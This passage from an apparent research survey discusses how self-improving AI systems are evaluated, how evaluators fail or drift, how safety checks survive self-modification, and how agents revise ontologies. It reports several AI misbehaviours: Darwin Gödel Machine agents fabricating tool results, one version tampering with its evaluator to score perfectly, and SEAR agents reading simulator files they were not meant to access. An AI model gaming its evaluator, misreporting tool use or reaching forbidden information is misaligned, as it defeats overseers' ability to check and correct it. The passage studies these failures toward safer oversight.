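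After 80 rounds, the system solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it solved 30.7 per cent, up from 14.2 per cent. It did worse without the archive or when the original agent made all the changes. The language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed.

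The design assumes that a system that scores higher on the benchmark is better at programming, and therefore better at improving itself. This is reasonable for a system that changes itself by programming. The improvements also carried over to other language models, and from Python to languages such as Rust and C++, so they were not specific to one test. But the benchmark measures only whether the code works.

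*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes a problem with a different measure. The agents sometimes invented the results of tools they had not run, so the researchers scored the system on reducing this behaviour. Some versions improved, but one reached a perfect score by interfering with the measurement instead of changing its behaviour. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change, but the system had been able to alter part of its evaluator.

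Even an evaluator that nobody tampers with can overstate progress. Suppose 80 versions of a system can each solve exactly half of all possible tasks, and each takes a test of 100 tasks. The best score will be about 62 by luck alone. Retesting the best version on new tasks would expose this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems that their makers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 60 per cent tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selecting it, and 22 per cent checked two or more reruns of the whole process. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, four compared an earlier procedure with a later one, using the same starting point and budget.

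### When a fixed evaluator fails

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains an unusually clear case of a frozen evaluator. In this robotics project, language models wrote control programs for robots and saved useful code and notes for later tasks. In some of the simulated runs, the agents had no outside judge and had to write their own tests of success. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a test of whether the robot had put an object in the right place and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. Nothing had moved in the three attempts that failed, so the sample contained no example of an object that moved but missed its target.

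The test passed 699 later attempts, 91 per cent of them wrongly. Because the agent also used the test to decide when to stop, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and every later session started with it. This run scored 4.6 per cent overall, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty test scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. Scores from identical setups in SEAR sometimes differ by 20 points, so luck may explain part of the gap.

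This agent had all the vocabulary it needed to describe an object that moved and missed, but no part of the system required it to recheck a saved lesson. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on real robots. In 87 of the 116 failed or partly failed attempts they examined, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen for itself, typically after a single incident. One agent decided that its arm could reach only 0.49 metres, which is true with the gripper vertical. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extends the reach to 0.56 metres, but the agent never tried this, and it failed on both test scenes that needed the extra distance.

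Physical systems are especially prone to such errors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automatic check of a robot's grasp can miss whatever its sensors don't detect. Training may then reinforce the faulty action, which the robot then carries out on real hardware.

An evaluator that was adequate at first may also stop being useful as the system improves. In one experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), an AI system wrote scientific papers and a fixed AI reviewer accepted or rejected them. The reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the final check. It agreed with human decisions on only about 78 per cent of human-written papers, so its approval was weak evidence that all 75 were good. The reviewer also gave the writing system no further guidance, because a better paper could not get a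 better verdict.

### Evaluators that change with the system

Developers could respond by improving the evaluator too, but its standards may then drift. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator using outputs it has already approved may reinforce its blind spots.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine tries to prevent this by changing its evaluators only at set times. The search runs in *epochs*. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents while the system develops candidate replacements for it. At the end of the epoch, each candidate takes a fixed test with known answers, called the *anchor*. The test might use, for example, a set of papers that human reviewers have already accepted or rejected. A candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on this test.

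Let *Q*(*e*) be the true score of evaluator *e* on the anchor. If every estimate of a score is within η of the true one, then

$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta.$$

If estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points worse than its predecessor. If the system compares exact scores on the whole anchor, η is zero and no replacement is worse. But the guarantee covers only the anchor, not the new work the evaluator will judge.

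In the main coding experiment, the system solved 82.1 per cent of the test tasks, against 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166. The gain in paper writing was larger, with the acceptance rate rising from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, but all four reviewers were AI systems.

The code reviewers also show that a rising anchor score can mean little. The system replaced its reviewer eleven times during the main coding experiment. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80 per cent of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last accepted 21 per cent of the failing patches, but only 35 per cent of the passing ones. The search had produced its best programmer before this reviewer took over, so the reviewers' verdicts probably contributed little. Most of the accepted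 changes were edits to code that the programmer and the reviewer share, and these edits may explain the improvement.

Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one confines them to its own standard. They therefore add a second test. An ordinary AI reviewer had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, so later reviewers earned credit for rejecting AI papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, although its agreement with human decisions fell from 84 to 80 per cent. But this rule rewards rejecting any paper in that pool, even if it is good. If the AI writer became better than people, equal acceptance rates would be an error, and the anchor of human-written papers would not reveal it.

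*OpenComputer* (2026) reports a more limited kind of revision, in which a system repairs programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On 450 simple tasks, the checkers disagreed with a separate reference evaluation 159 times and were at fault in 76 of those cases. The system repaired 68 of these within three attempts, which raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2 to 94.1 per cent. This works well for errors that the reference doesn't share, but if both accept the same bad result, there is no disagreement to prompt a repair.

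### Old verdicts under new conditions

Replacing an evaluator does not remove the scores it has already given, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a system keeps such scores.

The programs must check permission before taking protected actions. A language model repeatedly edits each program to make it more efficient. One possible edit is to cache a permission until the user's access token changes, and programs with this shortcut pass all the original tests. Then the rules change so that someone higher up can withdraw permission without changing the token. A program with the shortcut will keep acting after permission is withdrawn, while the original program is still correct because it checks every time.

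In 72 runs of this kind, every original program remained safe after the change. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe. The researchers then varied which test results the system used to choose a program to edit and a program to run.

| Results used to choose what to edit | Results used to choose what to run | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
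| Old | Old | 22 | 23 |
| New | Old | 22 | 23 |
| Old | New | 0 | 2 |
| New | New | 0 | 0 |

Checking the program to be edited made no difference unless the system also checked the one it was about to run. Another 48 runs used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of them, an unsafe program stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing because its old score was still the best, even though the archive contained a correct program. When the researchers updated the scores, the system chose correct programs in all 48 runs, although independent tests still found three unsafe ones.

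A detected failure can also persist because many systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. In one experiment, two language models were each given 42 unsafe programs to repair. In 14 of these 84 cases, all the proposed repairs failed. Keeping the current program left it unsafe in all 14 cases, while going back to the original program restored safety. Going back is safe only if the older program passes the current tests. If no older program passes, the system has to pause.

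These precautions did not remove the benefit of self-improvement. With full checking, the final programs in the main experiment were correct and still cost over 43 per cent less to run, not counting the cost of the checks. A system that revises its ontology needs similar precautions, because a stored theorem, like a stored score, may depend on a premise the system has since dropped.

### Adding terms without disturbing old proofs

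Logicians have a precise description of the safest kind of change to an ontology. Let *T* be the old theory and *T*′ a larger one that keeps all its axioms and adds new terms and axioms. *T*′ is a *conservative extension* of *T* if, for every statement φ that uses only the old terms,

$$T'\vdash\varphi\ \Rightarrow\ T\vdash\varphi.$$

The new theory can prove new things about its new terms, but nothing new in the old ones.

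Suppose the diamond maximiser's ontology contains the axioms that carbon is a kind of atom and that atoms have no parts:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Carbon}(x)\rightarrow\mathrm{Atom}(x)),\qquad \forall x\,(\mathrm{Atom}(x)\rightarrow\neg\exists y\,\mathrm{PartOf}(y,x)).$$

The agent now adds the kinds Carbon-12 and Carbon-13, with an axiom that every carbon atom belongs to exactly one of them. This extension is conservative because it rules out nothing that the old ontology allowed. In any situation that fits the old axioms, one could label every carbon atom Carbon-12, and the new axiom would hold. The extension stops being conservative if the agent also adds an axiom that at least one atom of each isotope exists. The agent can then prove that there are at least two carbon atoms, a statement in the old terms that it could not prove before.

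Conservative extensions are attractive for a self-improving system because they keep all its old proofs valid and a goal about carbon defined. But they also keep every false axiom. Suppose an old axiom implies that atoms have no parts, and the agent tries to explain isotopes by adding that each carbon atom contains neutrons as parts. The agent can now prove that there is no carbon. Because this is a new conclusion in the old terms, a rule that permits only conservative extensions would reject the change. The agent could still give each isotope a number and use it to predict the atom's mass, but it could not add that the number counts things inside the atom.

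The kitchen robot has the same difficulty with its gold-rimmed mug. It can add Gilded Ceramic as a new kind of Ceramic, but it will still prove from the rule "only Metal sparks" that gilded ceramic doesn't spark.

### Giving up an axiom

The theory of *belief revision* describes how to remove a statement. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave it its standard form in 1985. To revise a set of beliefs *K* by a new statement φ, one first gives up enough of *K* that it no longer implies that φ is false, and then adds φ:

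$$K*\varphi=(K\div\neg\varphi)+\varphi.$$

The result should be consistent, and one should give up no more than necessary. But logic alone doesn't determine which belief should go. Suppose an agent sees an electron come out of a carbon atom, and believes that

1. atoms have no parts,
2. whatever comes out of a thing was a part of it, and
3. the thing it is observing is an atom.

Giving up any one of these removes the contradiction. If light knocked the electron out of the atom, physicists give up the first belief. But when carbon-14 turns into nitrogen, an electron comes out of the nucleus, and many physicists in the 1920s concluded from decays of this kind that nuclei contain electrons. In the 1930s, Enrico Fermi instead gave up the second belief, proposing that the electron comes into existence during the decay. The two contradictions have the same logical form but different solutions.

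The standard theory handles this by ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how reluctant the agent should be to lose them, so whoever sets the ranking decides how the ontology will change. If the kitchen robot's designers rank "only Metal sparks" highest, the robot will respond to a sparking grape by relabelling the grape or distrusting its light sensor. If the robot sets its own ranking, it may prefer whichever repair lets it keep its fastest way of heating food. Under the standard theory, the agent also accepts every new observation, even one from a faulty sensor, and its vocabulary is fixed, so it can remove the axiom that atoms are indivisible but can't add the concept of a neutron.

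*Automated ontology repair* tries to do both. One common method finds every minimal set of axioms that produces a contradiction and removes at least one axiom from each set. If there are ten such sets of four axioms each, with none in common, there are 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) ways to remove one axiom from each. The program needs a rule for choosing among them, such as keeping axioms on which many others depend.

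Alan Bundy and Michael Chan studied repairs that also change the vocabulary, using examples from the history of physics. Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. One of their repair methods divides a quantity into visible and invisible parts, which leads to dark matter. Another makes a supposed constant depend on something else, which leads to a modified law of gravity. Both repairs remove the contradiction, so logic alone doesn't settle which is right. Most physicists prefer dark matter because of evidence from other observations. The choice could also change an agent's goal. Dark matter would outweigh ordinary matter by about five to one, so an agent built to maximise mass would have several times as much mass to care about if it accepted dark matter.

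### Designs that fix only part of the system

Several designs are meant to allow such repairs without giving the system full control over them. The simplest design keeps a small top level fixed and lets everything below it change. For the kitchen robot, the top level might contain the logic, the proof checker and the rule for accepting changes, while "Metal" and the axioms about sparks remain open to revision. The Two-Gate rule is such a top level for a learner. This design can correct a missing category, a false axiom or a bad bridging rule, as long as the top level can express the correction and the acceptance rule allows it. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle if people, not the system, vouch for the fixed part. But it depends on those people being right and on the lower levels being unable to reach the fixed part, and one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did reach part of its evaluator.

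In 2024 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving a self-modifying system *metagoals*, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind aims at stability and uses a result about *contractions*. Let *F*(*g*) be the goal that a system with goal *g* would have after a self-change, and let *d* measure how far apart two goals are. *F* is a contraction if, for some fixed *k* below 1 and any two goals *g* and *h*,

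$$d(F(g),F(h))\le k\,d(g,h).$$

Under suitable conditions, repeated self-changes then bring every starting goal closer and closer to the same final goal.

Suppose the robot gives a weight *w* between 0 and 1 to avoiding sparks, and each self-change replaces *w* with 0.5*w* + 0.2. A weight of 0.4 stays at 0.4. If an accident raises it to 0.5, the next values are 0.45 and 0.425, so the weight moves back toward 0.4. But if the designers chose a weight of 1, the same changes also move it toward 0.4. Stability therefore preserves the intended goal only if the designers make sure the changes lead to that goal.

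Goertzel's other kind of metagoal limits how fast goals may change, which gives people time to notice a mistake, but a hundred changes of 1 per cent can still add up to a completely different goal. Both kinds of metagoal assume a way to measure the distance between goals. This distance is easy to measure between two weights on the same term, but if one goal is about Metal and the other is about electric fields, someone has to translate between them first.

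*Bounded self-improvement* relies on many small changes instead. Steunebrink's example is AERA, a system designed by Eric Nivel and colleagues. Its designers give it a small initial program, some top-level goals and limits on what it may do. It then builds many small models that predict what will follow from a given situation, and relies on each according to how often its predictions come true. An early version learned to take part in spoken dialogue by watching people. If the kitchen robot worked this way, it would stop relying on "Food never sparks" after a few halved grapes sparked, and would keep its other models. This corrects errors that lead to failed predictions, but it assumes that the goals, the limits and the initial ways of describing sensor data are adequate.

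A final option is to separate the power to propose a change from the power to approve it. Gong and colleagues describe proposing, selecting and adopting an update as separate steps, and recommend independent verification and authorisation. In SEAR's main simulated experiments, for example, a separate judge tested the finished program on situations the agent had not seen and ignored the agent's claims of success. Even so, some agents found information they weren't supposed to have, such as the exact shapes of objects, in the simulator's files.

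An approver can also require more than one kind of improvement. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a language model that its developers improve through repeated rounds of attack and repair. They accept the update that improves safety most, provided the model still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions. One set of attacks succeeded 82 per cent of the time against the previous model and 14 per cent against the new one. A separate reasoning tool translates problems into logic, has the language model supply missing links between terms, and checks the resulting proof. The proof holds only if the translation and the links are correct, so someone still has to approve the links.

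Separate approval can correct any error that the approver can recognise, including a false axiom that the proposer would never question. How much it helps depends on whether the proposer and approver make different mistakes. If each overlooks one harmful change in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten does when they overlook the same changes. Chen and colleagues similarly require that the final grader in an evaluation not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development.

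Two checkers that share an ontology can easily make the same mistakes. If the robot mislabels foil as paper in its camera images, an approver who sees only the labels will repeat the mistake. An approver like VIRF's human expert therefore needs to see the proposed axiom along with the original camera images and sensor records, which the robot must not be able to delete.
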